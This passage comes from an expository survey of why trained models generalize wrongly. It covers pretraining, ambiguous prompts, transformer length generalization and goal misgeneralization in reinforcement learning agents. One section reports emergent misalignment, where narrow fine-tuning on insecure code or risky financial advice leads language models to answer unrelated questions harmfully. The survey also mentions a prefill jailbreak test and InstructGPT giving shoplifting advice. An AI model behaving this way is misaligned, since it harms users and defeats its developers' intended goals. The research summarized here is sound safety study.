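This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the artificial shifts. Only 162 of the 50,889 sketches counted as in-support, so the standard error of one network's accuracy on them is up to about 4 points. Averaging over networks does not remove this error because they were all tested on the same images. An image a tenth as likely under ImageNet is rare but still possible, so the split is between more and less familiar images. Pretraining also barely helped on the 8,080 ImageNet-V2 images that counted as out-of-support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these images look much like ordinary ImageNet photographs and may just be harder. If so, there was no extrapolation failure for pretraining to fix.

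### Better labels for a pretrained network

If pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but not with biased data, a developer might do better with a small unbiased dataset than with a large biased one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on recognizing blond hair in CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. They selected photographs of women only and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour. In this dataset, gender, age and hairstyle did not help predict the label.

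Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave little effective robustness. Fine-tuning the same network on 64 of the paired images gave high accuracy and good results on the worst group. Networks trained from scratch on the paired images were also robust, but needed many more examples to reach comparable accuracy. They also did worse on men, who did not appear in the paired images, so pretraining seems to have supplied what the small dataset lacked. However, the researchers used more than 64 images overall, because they chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 datasets of that size, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images.

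Pretraining and deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, each helped on satellite images from later years than the training data. Combining them helped most, and the two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, as we would expect if pretraining addresses unfamiliar inputs and reweighting addresses biased data.

Pretraining can also help identify which labels would resolve an ambiguity. In active learning, a network trains on a few labelled examples, a person labels the examples on which it is least confident, and the cycle repeats. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested this on Waterbirds in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*. A pretrained network disproportionately selected birds on the wrong background, although nothing marked them out. It needed a fifth as many labels as with random selection, and its average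 accuracy was 11 points higher when the number of labels was the same. The gains were smaller on three other datasets. For networks without pretraining, choosing the least confident examples either didn't help or made results worse.

A likely reason is that the pretrained network already represented birds and backgrounds separately. Tamkin and colleagues found that a linear classifier could tell combinations of bird and background apart far better using a pretrained network's features than using an untrained network's. Pretraining made the informative photographs easier to find, but it did not determine whether the bird or the background was the intended feature.

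### When the starting point is bad

Pretraining can also make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Salman and colleagues (2022), who pretrained a network on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which does not. The fine-tuned network was highly sensitive to tennis balls in images, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not. Fine-tuning did not remove this sensitivity, even though nothing in the CIFAR-10 data required it.

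Pretraining can be underspecified too. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained the same small transformer 278 times, varying only the initial weights and the order of the data. The data consisted of statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The network saw each city only as a code number, so it had to infer the map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every copy to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from elsewhere, but the test combined cities from both groups.

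The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, while accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Most copies did well on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning, with a median accuracy of 89%, whether or not they could handle the mixed ones. This is the pattern the theorem would suggest, since the mixed questions were outside the support of the fine-tuning data. Changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed, except among copies of middling quality. Choosing copies by pretraining loss would not have helped much, because only 2 of the 27 with the lowest losses were among the 15 best.

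To test whether the internal map caused the difference, Yang and Park continued pretraining two bad copies while also training their activations in one layer to be closer to those of a very good copy. They kept doing this during fine-tuning, and accuracy on the mixed test rose to 28% and 27%. Training the bad copies to reproduce the good copy's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%. The copies already agreed on most outputs, so training on outputs alone did not transfer the difference that affected accuracy.

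Giving a network the true coordinates of every city raised accuracy from 17% to 90% in a separate version of the experiment. That network had an extra input, so it is outside the original hypothesis class, and its success doesn't prove that the class contains an equally good predictor. Three of the 278 copies reached 40% accuracy, so underspecification explains the other failures if 40% is enough for users. If they need 90%, some of the failure could still be misspecification.

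The variation also appears in small language models. Yang and Park used two sizes of the Pythia language model, each with ten public pretraining runs that differ only in the random seed. They fine-tuned the model from each run on facts about invented people, then asked questions that required combining two of the facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% in the models with 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% in those with 410 million. We don't know whether the spread is as large in frontier models, and few developers could afford to pretrain one ten times to find out.

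Inspecting a pretrained model to predict how it will generalize would take less work, but Yang and Park found no measure that reliably predicted this for their city networks. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports more success with factual relations, such as the one between a subject and its attribute. If a linear classifier could read a relation's answers from a pretrained model's activations, the fine-tuned model generalized better on a new relation built from that one. This held in all 11 models tested, with correlations of at least 0.77 after controlling for any one of four alternative explanations, such as how well the model recalled the original facts.

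### Ambiguous prompts

A language model can also learn a task without any change to its weights. The user puts worked examples in the prompt, and the model applies the pattern to a new case. In this process, called *in-context learning*, the examples take the place of the training data, and the inductive bias comes from the model's earlier training. The examples are usually few, so they often fit several tasks.

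An early test was AmbiBench, which Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. Its sentences have two features that could each determine the label. For instance, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. As the number of labelled examples grew to twenty, the best model, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, identified the intended feature more accurately than the human participants. Neither large size nor human feedback was enough on its own to achieve this. All the models did worse than an ideal Bayesian learner, which would answer perfectly as soon as the examples ruled out one feature.

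The human participants had a bias of their own, toward negation. When the examples left open whether the label depended on a negation and the instructions didn't mention it, they still chose the negation every time. The correct answer to an ambiguous task is whatever its author intended, so sharing the author's biases is an advantage.

Tamkin and colleagues then took a large GPT-3 model that had not been trained on human feedback and fine-tuned it on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks. On the other two tasks, it then performed as well as the model trained on human feedback. Fine-tuning on similar but unambiguous prompts brought no improvement. The ability to use the evidence in an ambiguous prompt therefore depended on what the training data contained, as well as on the model's size.

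More evidence doesn't always override a model's strong bias. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two GPT-3 models 16 examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, then tested them on cases where the features disagreed. When the labels could depend on either the sentiment of a review or a feature such as its length or punctuation, both models strongly favoured sentiment. On tasks that compare two passages, the original GPT-3 tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions used the meaning.

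The researchers also tried to steer the instruction-trained model towards the less usual feature. Without steering, it followed that feature in 30.5% of the test cases. Adding examples that only this feature could explain raised the figure by 21.1 points, compared with 24.2 points for an instruction and 33.8 points for a written explanation after each example. These gains are averages, and some preferences persisted. When sentiment competed with punctuation, for example, the model continued to rely on sentiment despite both instructions and examples to the contrary.

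Later models have much larger training sets, but how they resolve an ambiguous prompt can still depend on accidents of pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. In one test, the prompt contained simple sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that did the arithmetic would answer 8, and one that continued the count would answer 4. OLMo3-32B, an open model, answered 81% of such prompts correctly after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

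The pretraining loss and ordinary benchmark scores were stable throughout, so neither would have revealed the change. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not eliminate them. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that recent pretraining data determine which is stronger at any moment. Larger models swung less on easy tasks but showed the same behaviour on harder ones.

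A user may not notice that a prompt is ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examined programming tasks with missing details and sampled up to 25 solutions to each. The solutions were less consistent on average than those for fully described tasks, but on a large share of the incomplete tasks they all followed a single interpretation. Checking whether several sampled answers disagree is equivalent to retraining with new seeds, and both methods miss underspecification when all the results reflect the same bias.

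### Emergent misalignment

In the worst case, fine-tuning data leave open how a model should behave in general, and the model's earlier training leads it to behave harmfully. Betley and colleagues (2025) took language models that had already had safety training and fine-tuned them on examples of insecure code. The models then sometimes gave harmful replies to unrelated messages such as "I am bored", a behavior called *emergent misalignment*. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with other narrow datasets, including risky financial advice.

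A model that gives bad advice only about money and one that gives bad advice about everything would both fit the financial dataset, which contains no other topics. Questions about anything else are therefore out-of-support. The model can probably express the narrow policy, since it behaved well on other topics before it was trained on this dataset. If so, the broad misbehaviour is a case of underspecification.

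*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions and found the broad one much easier to learn, by measures of efficiency and stability. This may be a form of simplicity bias. A model can give worse advice on every topic by making one change, but to give worse advice only about money, it must also learn when to apply that change. Whether something counts as one change depends on the representations built by earlier training. If the model already has a representation of harmful answers that is shared across topics, strengthening it will affect all of them.

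Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, looking for runs that fitted the financial data at least as well as others but gave less harmful answers elsewhere. With 24 test questions, some runs looked up to 17 points better on a 100-point scale. With 320 questions, the largest advantage was about 2 points, so most of the apparent difference had been noise. In most of their experiments, including ones with other models and datasets, lower training loss was associated with more misalignment.

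That trend mostly compares models that had learned more of the financial data with models that had learned less, although it resembles the falling line of a structural conflict, in which a better fit in training means worse behaviour in deployment. It shows that models usually become broadly misaligned on the way to a low loss, but not that a narrow solution would have a higher loss. Varying the schedule has the same weakness as varying the seed. The researchers also used LoRA, a common way to save computation by training only a small set of added weights, which limits the changes fine-tuning can make.

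One of their results is hard to explain by the spread of bad advice alone. They built two datasets from answers to chemistry questions on Stack Exchange, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and one with the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, even though good chemistry answers don't encourage harmful behavior. Fine-tuning may have partly erased the earlier safety training, which the new data didn't reinforce. That would still be underspecification, because a model that answered chemistry questions well and kept its safety training would fit the data too.

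The model's state before fine-tuning partly explains which questions get harmful answers afterwards. Zhang and colleagues used the activations that each test question produced before fine-tuning to predict how harmful the answers would be after it, and these activations explained between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions. Questions whose representations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also changed in more similar ways during fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how similar the changes were, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. A model's behaviour on a new question thus seems to depend on which training questions it represented similarly before fine-tuning.

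If pretraining settles what the fine-tuning data leaves open, the same data should affect different pretrained models differently. Wen and colleagues found this even within a single pretraining run. When they fine-tuned successive checkpoints on the same insecure code, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

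Developers could use this variation to choose which checkpoint to post-train. Wen and colleagues used their inexpensive tests to pick a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that generalized well and one at 4.9 trillion that did not, and gave both the same general post-training, including 1,000 safety examples. They then tested both against an attack in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful reply for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final one, although further pretraining had improved performance on the training distribution.

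## Why do transformers fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on?

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or digits, and in each layer a step called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from earlier positions. The same learned parameters can process sequences of many lengths, so a transformer trained on short inputs also produces answers for longer ones. Getting those longer inputs right is called *length generalization*, and transformers often fail at it. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which networks with up to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones.

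Adding and sorting have exact answers, so they make a fairly clean test of the competing explanations. A transformer that is right at every length also makes no mistakes in training, so it belongs to the near-optimal set. If the class contains such a transformer, structural conflict can't explain the failure. The failure is therefore due to misspecification if no transformer in the class computes the task at every length, and to underspecification if one does but training returned a different one. Longer inputs are out-of-support, so the training data can't distinguish between transformers that agree on all shorter inputs.

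For some tasks, misspecification is certain. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) points out that a transformer's computing time grows with the square of the input's length, so no transformer of any size can solve a task whose computing time must grow with the cube. But proofs of this kind only rule out a transformer that solves the task at every length. Tests stop at some length, and a large enough transformer could in principle memorize the answers up to that length. An impossibility proof is therefore weaker evidence about a failure at length 100 than it may seem. Zhou and colleagues treat it as a heuristic, because a transformer is unlikely to generalize well on a task that needs a different transformer for each length.

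### Tasks with short programs

Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP in 2021 as a programming language for describing what transformers can compute. A RASP program is a fixed list of steps with no loops. Each step either changes every token separately or collects information from earlier positions, as attention does. Zhou and colleagues restricted the language to operations they expected transformers to learn easily, and called the result RASP-L. RASP-L programs use only small numbers. They can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but they can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

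A RASP-L program can copy a sequence of any length if no token appears twice, because it can find the earlier occurrence of the token it has just written and output the token that followed it. If the sequence contains only two kinds of token, each one has many earlier occurrences, so the program would have to calculate which position to copy from, and RASP-L does not allow that.

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer trained to near-perfect performance is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

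- One transformer can compute the task at all lengths.
- A simple RASP-L program exists for the task.
- No shorter RASP-L program fits the training data but fails on other inputs.

The condition about all lengths excludes misspecification. The condition about shorter programs excludes underspecification, provided that training favours short programs.

Their experiments agreed with the conjecture. Transformers trained to count from one number to another, in sequences of up to 50 tokens, were almost perfectly accurate on sequences of 100 tokens. They also generalized to longer inputs when finding the most frequent symbol, copying distinct tokens and sorting. All four tasks have short RASP-L programs. The researchers found no simple program for addition, copying with repeated tokens or *Parity* (deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s), and transformers did not generalize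 on any of these tasks. On addition and Parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training. Generalization also depended on the variety of the training data, and a network trained on counting examples of a single length did not generalize at all.

Addition gives the clearest evidence of underspecification in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues put matching labels before the corresponding digits of the two numbers, so that the network could find the digits to add without calculating positions. Networks trained this way could add random numbers longer than those in training, but still failed when a carry had to pass through more digits than in training. A carry passes through a position only if the two digits there sum to nine, which happens one time in ten, so random sums almost never contain long carry chains. When the researchers sampled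 training sums with carry chains of all lengths, the networks generalized to the hard sums as well. The architecture and problem format had not changed, so the class of networks already contained a better predictor.

### Counting programs and an ideal learner

RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task lacked a program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced it with an extended version of C-RASP, a language from 2024 in which programs work mainly by counting. At each position $i$, a program can compute

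$$C(i) = \#\{\,j \le i : P(j)\,\},$$

the number of positions so far at which some condition $P$ holds. It can also add, subtract and compare such counts. To check that brackets balance, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets at each position. It accepts the string if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. A program can count the 1s in a string too, but it has no operation for finding whether the count is even. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes Parity.

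They then proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each length $n$, the learner is given the correct output for every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. Among the transformers that match all these outputs, it chooses one with close to the lowest possible complexity. The complexity measure penalizes extra layers and attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer), high numerical precision, large weights, and attention based on the distance between far-apart positions. If a C-RASP program computes the task, then for every $n$ above some length $N_0$, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to $n$ tokens.

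The proof works by elimination. A limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, even though infinitely many transformers could implement them. Every wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are that long. Eventually only correct algorithms remain. The theorem therefore assumes the inductive bias that selects among algorithms that fit the training data, and it does not specify how large $N_0$ is. Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialization produces something like one part of this bias, but they don't model gradient descent.

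C-RASP predicted the results of experiments with ordinary training. The researchers trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 simple formal languages and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers generalized on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found C-RASP programs and failed on the four that they had proved have none.

Those four failures are not necessarily due to misspecification. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that transformers can in principle express all the tasks in an earlier set of experiments, yet length generalization varied widely among them, in line with C-RASP. The language seems to cover the tasks that one simple algorithm can solve at every length, which is a smaller set than the tasks some transformer can perform at a given length. C-RASP is more informative about which predictors training can reach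 than about which ones transformers can express.

### Two ways to sort

Even when a simple program can solve a task, training may find a different solution. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this clearly in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained small transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. All the networks sorted lists of that length with 100% accuracy, and training continued until the loss was nearly zero.

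The researchers then switched off the attention in the second layer. Almost every network either sorted as well as before or dropped to about zero accuracy. The first group had learned an algorithm that needs only the first layer's attention, while the second group had learned one that needs attention in both layers. On lists longer than 16, the two-layer algorithm remained almost perfect and the one-layer algorithm failed.

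A network's initial weights affected which algorithm it learned. In experiments with numbers from 1 to 128, the researchers trained networks from 100 random seeds. When they drew both layers' initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, 26 of the 100 networks learned the two-layer algorithm. When they raised the second layer's standard deviation to 0.013, all the networks learned it. When they instead raised the first layer's to 0.012, none did. They suggest that the layer with larger initial weights receives larger gradients and develops first, so a first layer with larger weights may solve the task before the second becomes useful.

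This is an almost pure case of underspecification, in which a tiny change in initialization decides the outcome. A developer who happened to initialize the first layer at 0.012 would have seen all 100 seeds fail in the same way, as in the two-feature problem.

The difference in performance comes from numbers that are close together. The average gap between neighbours in a sorted list of $K$ numbers from 1 to $N$ is $(N+1)/(K+1)$. With $N = 128$, the gap shrinks from 7.6 in a list of 16 to 2.0 in a list of 64. Runs of consecutive numbers increase much faster than the gap shrinks. The chance that the next three whole numbers after a given entry are also in the list rises from about 0.14% at length 16 to about 12% at length 64. The one-layer algorithm handles such runs poorly even in short lists, but they are so rare in training that it still appears perfect, which is the problem the density-ratio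 bound describes.

Gatmiry and colleagues examined how the two-layer algorithm avoids the problem. In many of the networks that used it, the first layer handled numbers that are close together, and the second handled larger gaps. The first layer also seemed to narrow the second layer's search by giving it an upper limit for the next number. At eight times the training length, the first layer gave substantial weight to an average of 3.1 numbers at once, compared with 8.7 in networks that used the one-layer algorithm.

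A larger model class did not reliably help. With numbers from 1 to 256, the share of networks that learned the two-layer algorithm fell from 100% to zero as the token representations widened from 32 to 80 dimensions. A wider network can express more functions, but it can also distinguish close numbers with smaller weights, which may make the one-layer solution easier to reach. With a second attention head in each layer, however, networks generalized to longer lists at every width and initialization scale tested, whether or not they needed the second layer.

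The more complex algorithm is not always better. When the researchers trained the same architecture to find the smallest number in a list, the pattern reversed, and the one-layer solutions did better on longer lists. The two-layer solutions failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. They did better on some lists with repeated numbers, but this mattered less. A preference for simple solutions would therefore have helped with finding the minimum and hurt with sorting. Performance on longer lists depended on whether the inputs that an algorithm handled badly became more common as the lists grew.

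Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, so the result complicates the conjecture but may not contradict it. Every training list had the same length, and Zhou and colleagues had already found that training on a single length prevented generalization in counting. The networks are also very small. Four-layer versions showed a similar split, but nobody has shown that large language models end up with one algorithm or another in the same way.

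### Seven theories and 19 tasks

C-RASP is one of several theories about what transformers can do. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven of them on 19 tasks. They worked out whether each theory implies that each task is easy or hard for transformers, writing new proofs where none had been published. They then trained small transformers and tested them on inputs of the same size as in training and on inputs up to eight times as long as the longest in training. They also tested five pretrained language models, without letting them reason step by step. The table gives the number of correct predictions.

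| Theory | How it describes a transformer or a task | Same size (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Pretrained models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head picks exactly one earlier position | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | Fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits with gates that compare a weighted sum to a threshold | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count over earlier positions | 16 | 13 | 12 |
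| MPC | Many machines that exchange messages in a few rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | Limited information passes from the start of the input to the end | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | How many single-bit changes to the input would change the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | None | 11 | 10 | 15 |

The last row is a simple baseline computed from the same results. C-RASP did best among the theories that cover all the tasks, and it beat the baseline on the small transformers. But no theory came close to the baseline on pretrained models, which solved only two of the 17 tasks.

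Predictions of difficulty were more reliable than predictions of ease. Across the seven theories, 27 of the 34 predictions that a task would be hard at greater length were right, compared with 33 of the 68 predictions that a task would be easy. Part of the gap arises because most of the tasks were hard. Another reason, according to Altabaa and colleagues, is that predictions of ease usually rest on someone having constructed weights that solve the task, or merely on the lack of a proof that no such weights exist, and neither tells us what training will find. If the wrong predictions of ease concern tasks that transformers can express, something other than misspecification caused those failures.

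C-RASP's predictions of difficulty at greater length were wrong for only one task, in which the network must find an earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. Transformers generalized on this task in 5 of the 27 configurations tested. Basic C-RASP can't express the task for every input length, because it gives equal weight to every position it counts, while real attention depends on what each position contains. Huang and colleagues used an extended version that lets a program also look at neighbouring positions, and it can express some forms of the task.

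Four of the theories correctly predicted that Parity would be hard, and under three of those four, transformers as modeled cannot express it. But the networks failed on their own training data. With eight-bit strings and 65,536 training examples, training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five seeds, when guessing would give about 50%. A network that fits its training data this badly is far outside the near-optimal set, so none of the three failures defined at the start applies. The fault lies with the optimizer, because transformers can express solutions to Parity.

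Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory (2024) offers an explanation. Flipping any one of the $n$ bits in a string changes the answer to Parity. When the task is to decide whether most of the bits are 1s, the average number of bits whose flip changes the answer grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer computing a function as sensitive as Parity is also sensitive to small changes in its weights. Good solutions are therefore isolated, and gradient descent is unlikely to find them.

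Other failures also looked like problems of learning. Small transformers could not learn to tell whether a graph contains a given edge from feedback on the final answer alone, but they could with feedback on every edge. Accuracy on adding large binary numbers varied widely between seeds and improved with more data. The pretrained models failed to identify the majority bit in long strings, but the small transformers succeeded, so architectural limits are unlikely to explain the failure.

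### How long must the training inputs be?

Huang and colleagues proved that some training length is enough, but did not show how to find it. Yang and colleagues studied what length is needed, using a quantity called *length complexity*. For any two programs that compute different things, there is a shortest input on which they disagree. The length complexity for a given program size is the largest length of this input over all such pairs of programs up to that size. A learner that knows the size limit and has seen the right answer to every input up to that length can rule out every wrong program.

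Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute an upper bound on this length for C-RASP programs with two layers of counting. The proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Diophantine equation has a solution. For each equation, Yang and colleagues built a two-layer program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different symbols solve the equation. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string, just like the trivial program that always answers no. If an algorithm could compute a bound on the length complexity, then running the program on every string up to that length would reveal whether the equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do for all equations.

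The theorem also covers transformers that round numbers everywhere except inside attention. If they round there too, as fixed-precision computers do, the length complexity is computable but grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Yang and colleagues show that this can't be improved in the worst case. For example, a network that accepts any string with at least $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) copies of the letter *a* has a short description, because the number takes only 21 binary digits to write. But on any string with fewer than $2^{20}$ letters, it gives the same result as a network that rejects every string.

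Many wrong answers may therefore fit the data even when the class contains the correct one, the learner sees every input up to some length without noise, and the optimizer is perfect. For two-layer C-RASP, no general procedure can tell a learner when it has seen enough. These are worst cases, however. For simple tasks, such as deciding which of two letters is more common, fairly short strings are enough to rule out other one-layer programs of similar size.

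In the sorting experiment, the one-layer algorithm already made mistakes on consecutive numbers in short lists, so training on every possible list of 16 would have exposed them. Random sampling almost never produced such lists, so the obstacle was sampling rather than length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies the problems of length and sampling together for fixed-precision transformers.

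One task studied by Henry and colleagues is to decide whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared in a string. The answer is no for every string of 14 letters or fewer, so a network that always outputs no would fit any number of them. At length 15 the answer can be yes, but only about three random strings in a million contain every letter. At length 60, about 78% do. Henry and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. Below some length, their theorem guarantees nothing, however many examples there are. Just above that length, it requires an enormous number of examples, but this number falls exponentially as the examples get longer, until most of them are informative. Experiments with ordinary training followed the same pattern, and training on a few long strings often worked better than training on many short ones with the same total number of tokens. The constants in the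 theorem are too large for developers to use it to choose a training length.

The C-RASP theory implies that transformers should eventually generalize on Parity if strings contain at most $k$ 1s, because a C-RASP program can check whether the number of 1s equals any even number up to $k$. In practice, transformers fail even at $k = 50$. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang et al., 2026) explains this apparent exception using a proof that the number of examples needed is at most exponential in the program's length. The Parity program's length grows as a power of $k$. A program that checks whether a string has more than $k$ 1s grows only with the number of digits in $k$, so the bound on examples is far smaller, and transformers did generalize much better on that task.

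But an upper bound can't prove that this task requires so many examples. Altabaa and colleagues found Parity difficult to fit at all, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of the failure.

### Telling the network where each token is

Most transformers receive a *positional encoding*, extra information about where each token stands in the sequence. Changing the encoding changes the hypothesis class. For example, Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can tell whether a string of *a*s has even length without information about position. If the encoding alternates between two values, the network only has to read the value at the last position.

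A positional encoding also gives a network new ways to fit short inputs. If the network learns a separate vector for each position, the vectors for positions beyond the training length remain untrained. Gatmiry and colleagues argue that length generalization in tasks like theirs requires leaving out positional encodings. That seems too strong, because Zhou and colleagues achieved length generalization with learned encodings. They moved the training examples to random places in a longer window, so that every position's vector was trained.

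Altabaa and colleagues tried nine positional encodings, each with three sizes of network, and no encoding worked on every task. Encodings based on relative distance did well at finding an earlier occurrence of a token. For checking brackets nested to any depth, only one of the 27 configurations succeeded, a network without an encoding, and it did so on only one of five seeds. C-RASP has a simple program for that task, and the success confirms that a good solution was available and the other runs missed it.

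### Working step by step

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces a token. It can perform a larger class of tasks if it writes down intermediate results, known as *chain of thought*, and reads them back to continue. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth threshold circuits can solve. With unlimited chain of thought, transformers can simulate any computer program.

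Tracking the order of five objects through a long series of swaps, for instance, lies outside TC⁰ if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true. In that case, a transformer that must answer without writing intermediate steps is misspecified for the task at unbounded length, but one that can write down the order after each swap is not.

Chain of thought also makes some expressible tasks easier to learn. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to solve Parity by writing the running answer, even or odd, after each 1, with labels marking the positions. Most runs generalized to strings of length 50 once the training strings were longer than about 35. But the format has to suit the architecture. Accuracy on longer inputs fell when the researchers made transformers find the most frequent symbol by writing out intermediate steps in a format that needs a more complicated RASP-L program.

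A transformer that can express a step-by-step solution will not necessarily learn one that works on longer inputs. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, proved that if a C-RASP program can generate the chain of thought with a fixed set of symbols, the task it solves is still in TC⁰. For tasks outside TC⁰, the idealized learner of Huang and colleagues has no guarantee of length generalization, and it fails if the test inputs are long enough relative to the training inputs. For these tasks, chain of thought therefore replaces misspecification with underspecification.

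To simulate a computer, a transformer has to find the value most recently written to a memory cell, but transformers do not reliably learn to find the last of many similar entries. Kraus and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each cell its own label and recording only changes of value, so the network can work out a cell's current value by counting. For example, if a cell starts at 0 and the record shows three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the cell now contains 1. They proved, again for an idealized learner, that transformers given a supply of labels that grows with the problem can learn to simulate any computer program in a way that generalizes to longer computations. In experiments, labels and recorded changes improved the results of small transformers trained from scratch and of pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters.

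Looped transformers enlarge the class in another way, by repeating the same layers more times for harder problems. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives looped versions of RASP-L programs for copying, Parity and addition, and reports better length generalization than the baseline methods.

Pretrained models also gain a great deal from step-by-step reasoning. When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason before answering, it solved most of their tasks at every size up to 128, including many that no pretrained model had solved without reasoning. It still failed at adding long binary numbers and checking brackets, although the researchers attribute the bracket failure mainly to the unusual answer format they asked for.

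## Why do reinforcement learning agents pursue the wrong goal after the environment changes?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training adjusts the agent's weights to increase the reward it collects. If the environment then changes, the agent may keep its skills but use them to pursue a goal other than the one the reward was meant to encourage. This failure can look more purposeful than a transformer's wrong answers on long sums. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call it *goal misgeneralization* and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

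*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that gained reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost reward for visiting them in the wrong order. During training, a partner that took the right route often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong route, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe that it was losing reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, a loss of skill that did less harm than following the wrong partner.

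### The reward function can be right

A wrong reward function can also produce a skilled agent that works towards something its designers didn't want. Measuring the agent's reward in deployment can distinguish this problem from goal misgeneralization. An agent trained on a wrong reward function still scores well by that function, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly by the function it learned from. Shah and colleagues describe the training feedback in the second case as correct but underspecified, because more than one goal was consistent with it.

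This test requires knowing what the reward would have been, which isn't always possible. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. If its training included few harmful questions, "give an informative answer" would have fitted the data as well as the intended goal. But OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

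### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened across several random seeds, so retraining with a new seed would not have revealed that the training levels left the goal ambiguous.

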